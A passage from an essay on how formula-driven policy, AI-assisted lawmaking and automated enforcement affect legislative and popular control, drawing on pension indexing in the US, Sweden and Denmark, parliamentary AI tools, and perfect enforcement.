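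The analogy is weakest where machines might replace people. Augustus and his successors could do without voters, but they still needed soldiers, whose power was clear when officers killed Caligula. Implicit control had passed from citizens to the army, which used it for its own benefit. Rome and Florence therefore provide no evidence of how rulers would act if they needed neither citizens nor soldiers.

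## Policy that runs by formula without a vote

Modern parliaments have given away some of their decisions, mostly by writing formulas into law, and they started long before governments used AI. These formulas change spending, taxes or entitlements without a new vote. They usually have an index (a published number such as consumer prices), a trigger (the condition for acting) and an adjustment (what then happens to the payment or tax). Under the American pension law of 1972, for example, when the Consumer Price Index rose by at least 3 per cent, benefits rose by the same percentage. Congress removed the 3 per cent threshold in 1986, so pensions now follow smaller price rises too.

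People wrote these rules and anyone can read them, so they are a much simpler case than an AI system that drafts new ones. They are useful evidence because some have run for decades, long enough for legislatures to leave a decision to a formula and later want to make it themselves again.

### Why legislators give up a vote

Without an indexing rule, politicians can vote for higher pensions in an election year and take the credit. Yet by 1988, programmes making up more than a third of the US federal budget had indexing provisions, according to Weaver's *Automatic Government* (1988). Weaver studied debates over six policies, including food stamps, dairy price supports and Congress's own pay, and concluded that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit. Congressional pay is probably the clearest case, because few voters reward a politician for raising her own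 salary and a formula means she doesn't have to vote on it.

A formula also saves time. American pensioners got no general increase between January 1940 and September 1950, while prices rose by 75 per cent. Congress later acted more often, but clumsily. *Congressional Intent Concerning the 'Notch' Issue*, by Kelley and Humphreys, recounts how it passed increases of 15, 10 and 20 per cent between 1969 and 1972, attaching each to an unrelated bill (one tax reform and two extensions of the debt limit).

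Finally, a formula binds later legislators, or at least requires them to act if they want something different. Sometimes this is deliberate, as when five Swedish parties agreed on a new pension system in 1994 and wanted its rules to survive changes of government.

### The Social Security error

A tax on wages funds Social Security, the American public pension and disability programme. Until 1972 its actuaries deliberately assumed that wages would never rise. Wages did rise, so the tax kept bringing in more than forecast, and Congress periodically spent the windfall on higher benefits, as the Concord Coalition's *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund Part II* (2023) explains. Between 1940 and September 1972, Congress raised benefits by 342 per cent, while prices rose by 203 per cent. People worried about the cost could therefore see a formula that tied benefits to prices as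 a form of restraint.

President Nixon proposed automatic increases in Social Security benefits in 1969, but Congress eventually passed them in a rush. On 28 June 1972 Senator Frank Church offered an amendment to a debt-limit bill that had to become law by 1 July. The amendment combined a 20 per cent benefit increase with automatic increases from 1975, and it funded them by counting on future wage growth, which the old forecasts had left out as a safety margin. Both the increase and the new forecasting method bypassed the committees that would normally have examined them. The new forecasts assumed inflation of 2.75 per cent a year, but prices rose by 6.2 per cent in 1973 and nearly twice as fast in 1974.

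The formula contained an error that high inflation made serious. In simplified form, a new pension was a percentage of a worker's average past wages, and the 1972 law raised that percentage in line with prices. This works for retirees, because their past wages are fixed and only a higher percentage can protect them from inflation. But people still working usually get pay rises that already reflect inflation. When they retire, the formula applies a higher percentage to higher wages, so it compensates them twice for the same inflation.

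Suppose the percentage starts at 40 and both wages and prices rise by 7 per cent a year (these numbers are invented):

| Years after the law | New retiree's average monthly wage | Percentage paid | New pension | Pension if the percentage had stayed at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | 40% | $200 | $200 |
| 5 | $701 | 56% | $393 | $281 |
| 10 | $984 | 79% | $774 | $393 |
| 14 | $1,289 | 103% | $1,330 | $516 |

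New pensions grow by about 14.5 per cent a year (1.07 × 1.07 ≈ 1.145), and after fourteen years a retiree gets more than he earned at work. The real formula would have taken longer to get there because it averaged wages over many years, including old, low ones, and paid a smaller percentage on higher earnings. Even so, official projections showed that future benefits could exceed what workers had earned before retiring (Huston, Davies and Breslauer, 2021, *Social Security*).

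Congress had made the same mistake for years when it voted on each increase. Those increases also applied one percentage to current and future pensioners, which caused little trouble while wages and prices grew steadily. The 1972 law made the method automatic. Until then, a Congress that disliked the results could have declined to pass the next increase. Under the new law, it had to find the error, agree on a replacement and pass it while new pensions kept growing.

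That took about five years. In 1974 the programme's trustees reported that payroll tax rates would have to rise by 27 per cent to cover benefits over the following 75 years. The Senate asked a panel under William Hsiao to check, and the panel put the rise at 55 per cent. It blamed the formula for roughly half the long-range problem and falling birth rates for the rest. In 1977 Congress separated the two adjustments. Since then, the programme has used wage growth to set a worker's first pension and prices to adjust it afterwards.

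A second Hsiao panel had recommended using prices for both steps. This would have cost less in the long run and left Congress to decide whether pensions should grow faster than inflation. After years of hearings, Congress corrected the rule but chose the more generous formula, which meant giving up most of its control again.

People born before 1917 kept the old Social Security formula, while those born later had to use the new one, which generally paid less. High inflation after 1977 made the difference much larger than forecast, and many people born just after the cut-off felt cheated. A witness had described the problem in an addendum to his testimony, but Kelley and Humphreys found no sign that anyone followed it up. The Commission on the Social Security "Notch" Issue, which investigated the complaints in the 1990s, noted that they had gone on for more than a decade.

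### How much of the budget is left to decide

One programme with a bad formula is a limited problem. Steuerle, in *Our Fiscal Situation Threatens Democracy, Not Just The Economy*, argues that standing commitments have left the whole of Congress with too little to decide. He and Tim Roeper, both economists, devised the Fiscal Democracy Index to measure this:

index = (federal revenue − mandatory spending − interest on the debt) ÷ federal revenue

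In the United States, mandatory spending covers programmes such as Social Security and Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people, which continue without an annual vote. The Steuerle-Roeper Fiscal Democracy Index measures the share of federal revenue left after mandatory spending and interest on the debt. It stood above 60 per cent for most of the 1960s and between 20 and 40 per cent from the mid-1970s to 2000. It fell below zero in 2009, during the financial crisis. Steuerle told Kim (2025) in November 2025 that it was at zero again, this time without a recession.

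The February 2026 projections of the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's own forecaster, give the same result. According to the House Budget Committee's (2026) summary, federal spending is 23.3 per cent of GDP, and 75 per cent of it goes to mandatory programmes and interest. Those commitments therefore take about 17.5 per cent of GDP. Revenue is also about 17.5 per cent of GDP, so none is left for other spending. The same calculation for 2036 gives roughly minus 10 per cent of revenue.

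One objection is that a law remains a democratic choice until someone repeals it. Congress can change Social Security at any time, and if it doesn't, the most likely reason is that voters want their pensions. Leaving a programme unindexed doesn't keep it under legislators' control either. Without a vote, inflation reduces the real value of a fixed pension every year and pushes people into higher tax brackets if the brackets are fixed. *The More It Changes, the More It Stays the Same?*, a chapter on indexing in US tax and pension law, gives this as one possible reason for using a formula, which may preserve what legislators chose while the economy changes.

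Steuerle replies that for most of American history, new spending needed the agreement of both chambers and the president, whereas now spending grows unless the same three agree to restrain it. A programme that could not pass today may therefore continue because its opponents cannot agree on a replacement. He is right about this, and it weakens the claim that silence means consent.

But the index is a poor measure of popular control. It falls when Congress votes for a tax cut without paying for it, even though that vote is a deliberate decision. Congress can also still spend money when the index is zero. About a quarter of the 2026 budget depends on annual decisions, and the government in effect borrows the money for it. The index is a better measure of how painful it would be to change direction, because a new majority that wants to spend more without borrowing has to raise taxes or cut other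 spending.

The pressure isn't limited to the United States. In *An Index of Fiscal Democracy*, Streeck and Mertens (2010) also calculated the index for Germany. They describe programmes whose built-in costs grow like compound interest until they far exceed what anyone expected.

### Sweden's balancing mechanism

Sweden's pension formula can reduce pensions, which makes it a harder test of whether politicians will leave a formula alone. The public pension system collects 18.5 per cent of pensionable income, a rate that is meant to stay fixed, and spends most of it on current pensions. If money runs short, pensions therefore have to grow more slowly or fall. Under the old system, the government would have had to persuade parliament to put in more money.

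In normal years pensions follow average earnings, minus 1.6 percentage points. Every year the government also sets a balance ratio, as the Swedish Ministry of Health and Social Affairs' *The Swedish Pension Agreement and Pension Reform* (2010) sets out:

balance ratio = assets of the pension system ÷ its liabilities

If the ratio falls below 1.0000, the system owes more than it has, and the mechanism lowers the yearly adjustment. For example, if earnings rise by 3 per cent, a monthly pension of 10,000 kronor would normally rise by 1.4 per cent, to 10,140 kronor. With a ratio of 0.9549, it instead falls to 10,140 × 0.9549, or about 9,683 kronor. Once the ratio is back at 1 or above, pensions rise faster than usual until they reach the level that earnings growth alone would have produced.

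The mechanism was less complete for good years. The agreement provided for pensioners and workers to share any surplus the system did not need, but in 2010 the parties still had not settled when or how. This fits Weaver's theory fairly well, since politicians automated the cuts, for which they would be blamed, before the bonuses. But they may have done so only because shortages seemed more urgent.

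Settergren, the economist responsible for developing the mechanism, admitted in an introduction to the system, *Financial and Inter-generational Balance?* (2003), that this kind of financial stability inevitably puts the value of pensions at risk. The 2008 stock market crash reduced the pension reserves and pushed the ratio below 1, triggering the first cut, which was due in 2010, an election year. Politicians responded by spreading the adjustment over a longer period, and pensioners also received tax cuts.

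Pensions nevertheless fell in money terms in 2010 for the first time. The Swedish pensions agency, Pensionsmyndigheten, acknowledged in *Orange rapport och Sveriges pensioner år 2008* (2010) that many pensioners had noticed the fall despite the tax cuts and that Swedes were talking about pensions more than ever. Another cut was due in 2011. The agency's *Orange Report 2009* gives a ratio of 0.9549 for that year, which lowered the adjustment by 4.5 per cent. The system was 323 billion kronor short at the end of 2009 and would have been 410 billion short without the mechanism.

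Weaver and Willén (2014), in *The Swedish pension system after twenty years*, conclude that a pension system run by formula can last if politicians support it, but that electoral pressure against visible cuts has still affected Sweden's. The rule was supposed to shield politicians from blame in bad years, but it did so only partly, because pensioners knew that parliament had written it and could rewrite it. Parliament softened the first cut but kept the rule, which could be seen either as a failure of the rule or as fairly good evidence that democratic feedback still worked.

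### Denmark's retirement age

Denmark uses a formula but keeps a vote. A 2006 welfare agreement between government and opposition parties ties the retirement age to life expectancy, and parliament must decide every five years whether to pass the next increase. Each decision takes effect about fifteen years later, which gives people time to plan. On 22 May 2025 parliament voted by 81 to 21 to raise the age to 70 for everyone born after 31 December 1970 (Kaufmann 2025, *Retirement in Europe*). The age was 67 at the time and already due to reach 69 in 2035.

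The governing Social Democrats voted for this increase even though their leader, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen, had said in 2024, "We no longer believe that the retirement age should be increased automatically", according to MyJoyOnline. The employment minister said that her party would not vote for another increase under the existing system and would negotiate a fairer system before 2030, according to HCAMag's *Denmark to raise retirement age to 70 by 2040*. The Local's *Denmark to get ‘highest retirement age in Europe’* (2025) notes that in 2022 a government commission had proposed a weaker link between retirement age and life expectancy, which it considered affordable.

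The Danish vote was more than a formality, even though the governing party seemed not to believe in the increase it passed. Because of the deadline, the party had to explain itself in public and commit to a date for changing the rule. Under a fully automatic system, the retirement age would have risen without a debate in parliament, and Frederiksen could have kept her doubts to herself. The increase also passed with broad support, so many members may have agreed with the minister that later retirement was necessary to give future generations decent welfare.

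### When legislatures took control back

Pensioners and workers in Sweden and Denmark could see what they stood to lose and when. A Swedish pensioner could compare this year's payment with last year's, and a Dane born in 1971 could work out exactly how much longer she had to work. The losses also affected a large part of the electorate in the same way at the same time, so people didn't have to find others in the same position before they could complain.

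The American correction of 1977 fits this pattern less well, because the error gave new pensioners too much and they had no reason to protest. The warning came instead from the annual reports that the trustees had to publish, which by 1977 showed reserves within a few years of running out. Congress therefore had a deadline, and every contributor and pensioner stood to lose if it did nothing. The decline that Steuerle describes has no such date. When commitments use up revenue that might have paid for a new childcare programme, no parent is told that her child has missed out on a place. That may be one reason why nobody has reversed the decline.

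Rules that would impose cuts on Congress itself have a poor record. Brookings' *The Perils of Automatic Budgeting* argues that most American attempts to balance the budget automatically have failed. Rules seem to survive most easily when their costs are hard to see, and these are not necessarily the rules voters prefer.

In all three pension cases, people could also read the formula. Outside actuaries could trace the American error to one term, the rising percentage, and Congress could change that term and leave most of the programme alone. Sweden publishes its pension system's balance sheet every year and sends each participant a statement in an orange envelope (Boado-Penas, Settergren and colleagues, 2019).

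Even the government that runs a written formula can find it hard to understand. Congress overlooked the gap it created in 1977, partly because the rules were so complicated that staff struggled to construct typical examples. The Swedish ministry wrote a handbook because the politicians and officials who had designed the pension system were leaving, and their successors would have had to piece together how it worked from years of bills and committee reports.

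A learned model would make this harder. It derives its rule from past cases, and the rule is typically a very large set of numerical weights instead of a sentence in a statute. If a ministry replaced its pension formula with a model that estimated what each retiree needs, two neighbours with similar careers might get different amounts, and neither could tell whether the difference was a mistake. If the ministry updated the model every few weeks, newspapers would have no single cut to report. Retirees would still see their own payments fall, as people do when a welfare system misjudges them individually, but they would take longer to find out that others had lost money too.

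Auditors could test the model on a thousand invented workers with simulated inflation of 10 per cent, and would probably catch an error like the one of 1972 sooner than Congress did. But they might not find a term in the model to correct. The ministry would have to retrain the model and test it again, and the new version might treat other people differently in ways nobody intended.

Legislators could also require some of the missing features by law. They could allow updates only once a year and make the ministry publish the average gain or loss for each age and income group before each one. They could copy Denmark and vote on every update. But members would have no readable rule to amend, so they could only accept the new version, reject it or ask the ministry for another.

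## Parliaments, executives and AI that drafts law

In most parliamentary systems, ministries write the bills that pass, and members of parliament question, amend and vote on them. Members can read an ordinary bill, though they often lack the time. AI can now help ministries write bills and help members examine them. Whether it strengthens the executive or the legislature depends largely on which has the staff, data and software to check a text.

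### From request to vote

Suppose a member wants to change the rules on housing support. Somebody has to turn her idea into legal text, officials have to send the bill to a committee, and other members have to understand it before they amend it and vote.

| Step | What AI can do | Who owns the tool | What a member still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Turn an idea into legal text | Mostly commercial suppliers in the US Congress | What the bill is for, and whether to put her name to it |
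| Referral | Suggest a procedure and a committee | The lower house, in Brazil | Whether to challenge the choice |
| Analysis | Summarise the bill and answer questions about it | The lower house, in Italy and Brazil | What to ask, and which evidence to believe |
| Amendment | Put a change into the required form and group similar ones | The lower house, in Italy and Brazil | What to change, and which changes to support |
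| Vote | Prepare a briefing, or check a member's identity in a remote vote | The lower house, for identity checks in Brazil | How to vote |

Lawyers in the US House of Representatives' Office of the Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into bills. Staff and lobbyists increasingly bring them drafts from ChatGPT or Claude, according to MixNews' *ChatGPT и Claude всё чаще пишут законопроекты для Конгресса США* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Politico report. One complaint is that checking such a draft can take longer than writing the bill from scratch. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) also covers this complaint. A layperson can easily miss the errors. A tax deduction, a tax credit and a direct grant can sound alike in ordinary language but have quite different legal effects. A draft that defines "state" as one of the fifty states may exclude the District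 of Columbia and Native American reservations from a federal programme.

These lawyers don't have the commercial AI tools that members and lobbyists use. If the lawyers' workload keeps growing, members may be tempted to introduce AI drafts without consulting them. MixNews notes that nobody has yet identified a measure written entirely by AI that either chamber voted on, but staff are reluctant to discuss their use of AI.

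In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The 36-member council approved it unanimously. Rosário revealed ChatGPT's role only after the ordinance took effect, and told the Associated Press that his colleagues would never have voted on it if they had known.

The councillors lost less control than the story suggests, since Rosário chose the aim and they could all read a short text about water meters. But they lost a reason to look for the mistakes that language models tend to make, such as references to laws that don't exist. That would matter much more with a bill of several hundred pages. In AI guidelines published a year later, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, recommended that parliaments run small pilot projects, maintain strong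 human oversight and set rules for disclosing AI use in the legislative process (IPU, 2024).

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies launched a suite of AI tools called Ulysses in 2018. One tool sends members' drafting requests, more than 20,000 a year, to the right group of specialist lawyers. According to the public-service network Apolitical, specialists review the tool's suggestions before they go out. The OECD's *Ulysses* (2026) instead reports that requests go through automatically when the system's confidence exceeds 90 per cent. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the tool, but under the OECD's description nobody checks the routing of those requests.

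A misrouted drafting request probably delays work by a few days. The choice of committee can matter more, because an agriculture committee might treat a pesticide bill very differently from a health committee. AI agents now help Brazil's Chamber of Deputies choose among its 30 permanent committees and decide whether a bill needs a debate in the full house, according to another OECD entry. People still review these choices, according to Apolitical. But the Chamber analysed and distributed 11,201 proposals in 2025, or about 45 per working day, and officials who see that many sensible suggestions may stop looking closely for a bad one.

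The Italian Chamber of Deputies has gone further with amendments. Deputies already use a tool that puts their changes into the set formulas amendments must follow, according to an Italian Senate dossier that includes the Chamber's own account. The Chamber developed the tool from a proposal by a group of universities. A second part of the platform answers deputies' questions about a bill, using only briefings by the Chamber's staff and written evidence from witnesses, and links each claim to its source document. The Chamber also has two chatbots: Norma, which answers questions about legislative statistics, and DepuChat, which tells citizens what their deputies have been doing.

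This design makes it easy for a deputy to check an answer about the text, but it can't supply evidence that parliament never received. If the ministry's estimate of what a housing bill will cost is the only one on file, the chatbot can do little more than repeat it accurately.

### How widely parliaments use AI

About 88 per cent of parliaments report using AI, according to preliminary survey data in the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), a summary of a meeting in Rome of officials from 23 parliaments. Like the OECD's count of governments, this figure doesn't measure how much each parliament relies on AI.

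COSAC (2026), the conference of parliamentary committees on EU affairs, surveyed European parliaments and received 36 responses, from national parliaments or single chambers and the European Parliament. Eighteen respondents used AI to draft or summarise documents and 16 for research, but only five used it to analyse legislative proposals and none to manage letters from citizens. As far as they know, parliaments are therefore using AI more for office work than for scrutiny. The officials in Rome thought that much of the use was informal and undeclared, and some members were buying tools with their own allowances.

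In March 2024 the US House banned staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because its cybersecurity office feared that House data would leak (Reuters, *US Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot, Axios reports*, 2024). Eighteen months later the House was offering staff up to 6,000 Copilot licences for a year (Axios, *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House*, 2025).

By the summer of 2026, congressional staff were using chatbots for speeches, questions at hearings and some amendments, according to The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT as Congress Ramps Up*, which relays reporting by the Washington Post. Congress's rules let AI help with a draft but not finalise legislation. Most of the staff who spoke to the Post didn't know the rules, and enforcement depends on staff policing themselves or reporting colleagues. Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office submitted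 an amendment to a defence bill whose summary still contained the words "Claude responded:". She said a person had written the amendment itself.

Senate staff have three chat assistants but no approved tools that can carry out a series of tasks on their own, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (2026). The stated reason is security. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* reports that the Senate's AI policy isn't public. Voters therefore cannot read the rules for the software that helps prepare their laws.

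A parliament that relies on an outside supplier for its AI tools can also lose access to them. One parliament told the meeting in Rome that its supplier had switched off a model two weeks earlier, so officials had to find and test a replacement at short notice. In-house systems may reduce this risk, though Brazil's Chamber gives its staff Claude, Gemini and GPT as well as its own assistant. The US House may soon have more in-house AI. In July 2026 the chair of a House subcommittee asked for money to develop an AI agent connected to the chamber's data, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairwoman Bice Requests Funding for House AI Agent* (2026).

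### Executives that draft with AI

The most ambitious plan comes from the United Arab Emirates, where the government doesn't need an elected parliament's consent. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is meant to use AI to write laws and suggest changes to existing ones. It would link legislation to court rulings and public services so that officials could follow a law's effects. The Financial Times reported that the government expected to make laws 70 per cent faster. The country's Federal National Council is advisory, and the rulers appoint half of its members. The plan is therefore evidence of what an executive would like to do with AI, but not of how a parliament with real powers would respond.

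American agencies are a closer test, since Congress often leaves them to write detailed rules under its laws. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, had built an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal rules and hoped to eliminate half of them. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write rules with Google's Gemini. The department's chief lawyer told staff that rules only had to be good enough. Officials still decide whether to issue or repeal a rule, and they usually have to publish a proposal and consider comments first. But if AI writes the proposal and sorts the comments, officials may sign a rule after reading little of either.

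Albania went furthest in how it described its AI system, Diella, which began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's online portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would keep corruption out of public contracts. But the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, which a government technology agency had built.

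People can also decide the result of a tender before software evaluates the bids. If officials require a bidder to have built three bridges of the same unusual type, and only one firm has, even impartial software will choose that firm. By December 2025, Albanian prosecutors were investigating suspected tender-rigging at the agency that built Diella. Parliament can still question Rama and remove him. Calling the software a minister mainly makes it harder for the public to see that he and his officials are answerable for what it does.

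### Why the balance could tip to the executive

Ministries already have more specialists than most parliaments, and they hold the records that show how a policy works. They can train or test a model on those records while a parliamentary committee waits for a summary. Several respondents to the COSAC survey rely heavily on their governments for information. Of the 36 respondents, 29 ask their government for material explaining complex EU proposals, and 16 have their own team of experts to analyse proposals. Governments don't write EU proposals, so relying on them for explanations is less circular than letting a ministry explain its own bill, but they negotiate over the proposals and have positions to defend.

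AI could add speed to these advantages. Suppose a committee has 600 hours a year for scrutiny and a typical bill needs 15 hours, of which nine go on reading and research and six on hearings and bargaining. (All these numbers are invented.) If AI makes the reading k times faster, then:

bills the committee can examine = 600 ÷ (9/k + 6)

Without AI, the committee can examine 40 bills. If AI cuts the reading time for each bill from nine hours to one, the committee can examine 85. Even if reading took no time, it could examine no more than 100, because witnesses still have to speak and members still have to reach a deal. Now suppose the ministry uses AI to produce four times as many bills.

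| | Bills from the ministry | Hours each bill needs | Hours available for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| Only the ministry uses AI | 160 | 15 | 3.75 |
| The ministry and the committee use AI | 160 | 7 | 3.75 |

The committee falls behind the ministry even with good AI tools, because in this example AI speeds up nearly all of the ministry's work but only part of the committee's.

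Real drafting offices face limits of this kind. Over the two years of the last Congress, 61 House lawyers and 19 support staff prepared more than 30,000 drafts, nearly three times as many as members introduced. That is roughly one per lawyer every working day. In the first 60 days of the current Congress, the office received 5,623 requests, 72 per cent more than two years before. These requests came from within the legislature, and AI may explain little of the increase because they date from early 2025. But they show how little spare time the office has to correct bad AI drafts.

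A government might use AI to write longer bills or move more of the detail into regulations. It probably wouldn't quadruple the number of bills, since ministers have to agree on each one and find time for it in the full chamber. The harm to parliament depends on what happens to a text that nobody has time to examine. An overloaded committee can let a bill die if it needs a positive vote and the government has no reliable majority. But when a rule takes effect unless legislators stop it, the executive gains from every rule they overlook. The US Congress, for example, can pass a resolution to overturn an agency's rule, but the president can veto the resolution.

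### Why cheap analysis could help parliaments more

AI that does the work of a competent analyst could help a member of parliament with two assistants far more than a ministry with a hundred lawyers. A member who currently reads only the summary of most bills could ask which clauses contradict existing law, compare a proposal with versions from other countries and arrive at a hearing with better questions. At an IPU panel in July 2026, speakers warned that many parliaments, especially in the Global South, needed stronger technical advice and research support (IPU, 2026).

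There is some evidence that the tools help. Of the 33 respondents to COSAC's question about benefits, 24 had noticed time savings in drafting or research. These are parliaments' own impressions, though, and Denmark's parliament said it was too early to tell. Brazil has had Ulysses for years, but Apolitical acknowledges that nobody has published a measured gain in efficiency or accuracy.

The parliaments that need help most may also be the slowest to get it. According to the IPU meeting, the main barrier is a lack of capacity, followed by a lack of money, and the least digitally mature parliaments have almost no rules for AI. Individual members can use AI without waiting for their institution. Senator Tommy Tuberville, for example, asks ChatGPT about the health programmes Medicare and Medicaid while driving across Alabama. He told the Washington Post that he doesn't know whether the answers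 are fully correct but that they "put you on the right path".

That could replace dependence on a ministry with dependence on whoever supplies the answers. In June 2026, the chair of the Committee on House Administration told a hearing on the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff, that technology companies and think tanks were rushing to offer Congress AI tools for policy analysis. A think tank that wants a bill to pass has an interest in how its tool summarises that bill. A research service that answers only to the legislature would be safer, if it kept enough people who could tell when an answer was wrong. The officials in Rome worried that AI was taking over the routine work through which junior staff learn how parliament operates. A parliament might not notice that it was losing this kind of practical knowledge, which may have helped Florence restart its republic.

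AI analysis will probably help legislators most with problems they can find in the text, such as a missing definition or a clash with another law. It will help much less with predicting a bill's effects, because that often requires the ministry's data. If a bill changes housing support, a model can take only seconds to find the clause that excludes lodgers, but nobody can calculate how many families will lose money without tenancy and income records. A legal right to those records may therefore help a parliament more than a better model would.

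### What would decide between the arguments

A simple count of amendments would mislead, because AI makes them easier to write. The Italian Senate told COSAC that members could misuse AI for procedural obstruction. A better measure would be the share of government bills that parliament changes in substance against the minister's wishes. If this share rises after members get AI tools, easier access to analysis is probably helping them. If it falls while bills multiply or grow longer, the executive is more likely to be benefiting. Weak governments also lose more votes, so researchers would have to compare periods with similar majorities.

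Time per bill is easier to record. Clerks could publish each bill's length and the hours a committee spends on it, including hearings and debate. If only reading time fell, that could simply mean that the tools work, but a drop in the time members spend questioning witnesses would be more worrying, because software can't do that for them.

A parliament could report whether its staff can run the ministry's model before a vote, using the ministry's data with names removed, and change the model's assumptions. An auditor could test this access by asking the staff and the ministry to estimate the cost of one past bill, then comparing both estimates with the actual cost.

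All these measures would be more useful if legislatures introduced the tools gradually. In 2025 the House had only a limited number of Copilot licences for each office. If a legislature gave its first licences to committees chosen at random, researchers could compare their work with that of committees still waiting. They could repeat the comparison in small and large parliaments. If the tools help understaffed legislatures most, the gains should be largest in small parliaments.

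## Automated enforcement and the loss of noncompliance as a signal

People may still refuse to follow a law that passed with little scrutiny, and their refusal can influence government even when complaints go unanswered. Someone who breaks a rule for years without harming anybody shows her neighbours that people can live by a different one. If enough of them do the same, police lose interest, juries acquit, and legislators change the law or let it fall into disuse. Most of these people never meant to send a message, so their influence is closer to implicit than explicit control.

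In early American law, judges interpreted constitutional privacy rights in ways that made evidence harder to collect, according to the law professor William Stuntz, whose argument appears in Zittrain (2008), *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*. This limited the enforcement of unpopular laws without repealing them, first those against heresy and sedition and later those regulating railroads and trusts. Noncompliance can also limit enforcement without help from judges. The National Academies' *Managing Speed* reports that when most drivers think a speed limit is unreasonable, large numbers ignore it, the violations overwhelm police and courts, and officers may become reluctant to enforce it.

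The American speed limit of 55 miles an hour followed roughly this course. The United States adopted it nationally in January 1974 to save fuel during the oil crisis, and states that refused it risked losing federal highway money. By the mid-1980s most drivers on rural interstate highways were exceeding it. Montana fined daytime speeders five dollars for wasting fuel. Congress let states raise the limit on rural interstates to 65 in 1987 and repealed the national limit in 1995.

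Fuel had also become cheap again, and western states resented the federal condition, both of which contributed to the repeal. Friedman and colleagues (2009) attributed some 12,500 road deaths between 1995 and 2005 to the higher limits that followed. Mass speeding gave Congress useful evidence that people found the rule unreasonable, but it couldn't show whether the rule was a bad one.

### What 10,000 rule-breakers reveal

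Suppose a city bans people from renting out a spare room, and 10,000 residents who reject the ban take lodgers anyway (the numbers here are invented). If random inspections catch 2 per cent of them each year, about 8,200 will never have been fined after ten years (10,000 × 0.98<sup>10</sup>). By then residents will have seen how lodgers affect a neighbourhood, and a councillor who wants to end the ban can point to thousands of ordinary households that have taken them.

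Now suppose the city matches water meters to tax records and finds every lodger.

| Detection | How residents respond | Fines a year | Living by another norm unpunished | What the city can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | They keep their lodgers | 200 | 9,800 | That the alternative works, or that it doesn't |
| 100% | They keep their lodgers | 10,000 | 0 | That thousands of people object, all at once |
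| 100% | They give up their lodgers | 0 | 0 | Almost nothing |

If everyone complies, the city records no breaches, whether residents agree with the ban or merely submit to it. The rooms stay empty, so nobody finds out whether lodgers would have caused trouble. In practice, some residents would probably pay and others would give up, but the record still wouldn't show how many gave up.

Better detection also changes the law in a way that is easy to overlook:

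expected yearly cost of breaking the rule = chance of getting caught × fine

If inspectors catch 2 per cent of the residents who break the ban each year, a €500 fine costs each of them €10 a year on average. The council may have chosen €500 because it expected most of them to get away with it. Matching the records to catch everyone raises that average to €500, fifty times as much, without anyone amending the ban. To keep the average at €10, the council would have to cut the fine to €10. But buying software is usually an administrative decision, so elected members may never consider the change.

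### From catching offenders to preventing offences

Perfect enforcement means detecting and punishing nearly every breach of a rule, or making breaches impossible. Jonathan Zittrain, an American law professor, expected it to spread through "tethered" appliances, which their makers can alter after selling them.

Zittrain describes three ways of using such devices. A maker can design a device to prevent a breach, as a road engineer installs a speed bump to prevent speeding. A court can also order changes to devices that people already own. In 2006 a Texas court ordered EchoStar, a satellite television company, to switch off recording in customers' boxes that infringed a rival's patent, except for 192,708 of them. That order was on hold pending appeal when Zittrain wrote. A device can also report on its owner. The FBI had secretly ordered a carmaker to turn on the microphones of an in-car assistance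 system so that agents could listen to the occupants.

Catching violations allows some feedback that preventing them does not. A driver caught by a camera can still go to court and say why she was speeding, and if enough drivers do this, a judge or a journalist may notice. If her car cannot exceed the limit, she has no case to bring. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), Woodrow Hartzog, another law professor, told that year's conference on robots and law that perfect prevention was even more problematic than perfect enforcement.

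Mistakes are a large part of the worry. Zittrain gives the example of an American-funded service that helped Iranians get around censorship but filtered out pornography. It blocked every site with "ass" in its domain name, including usembassy.state.gov. That error was easy to spot and fix, but others might not be. If governments had been able to erase every copy of *Ulysses* when they banned it, no copies would have been left when officials later lifted the ban.

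He also argues that a law normally needs help from many people, and that their willingness to help is information. For example, a smoking ban depends on bar owners to enforce it. A city could instead wire sensitive smoke detectors in every bar to a central office. Smokers might behave the same either way, but the city would no longer find out whether bar owners thought the ban was worth defending. It would also need far fewer enforcers, and so would lose some people who might have refused an abusive order or told the press about it.

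Even the people a rule protects may want some breaches to continue. Copyright holders sometimes leave infringing film clips online because they haven't decided whether the clips hurt sales or advertise the film. Automatic blocking keeps such clips offline even if the copyright holders would have left them up.

Michael Rich's *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), as quoted by Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, treats drunk driving as the easiest case for automated prevention. The offence requires a machine, a measurement of blood alcohol essentially defines it, and the harm is severe. Rich thought speeding, red lights and seat belts might come next, along with some internet crimes. But he found complicated constitutional and policy problems even with drunk driving, and expected more as the method spread. Drunk driving is also an easy case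 because hardly anyone defends it as another way to live. A car that would not start for a drunk driver would therefore deprive legislators of very little information they need.

It is harder to decide what to do about breaches the state has detected and would rather ignore. Hartzog and colleagues ask whether a legal system can legitimately tolerate them, and cite Christina Mulligan's *Perfect Enforcement of Law: When to Limit and When to Use Technology* (2008). The problem will probably spread to more rules. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* argues that AI could drastically expand the types of law that machines can enforce. It offers breathalysers as a warning, because American courts have found serious flaws in the devices and their software, yet defendants still struggle to obtain the source code.

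### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

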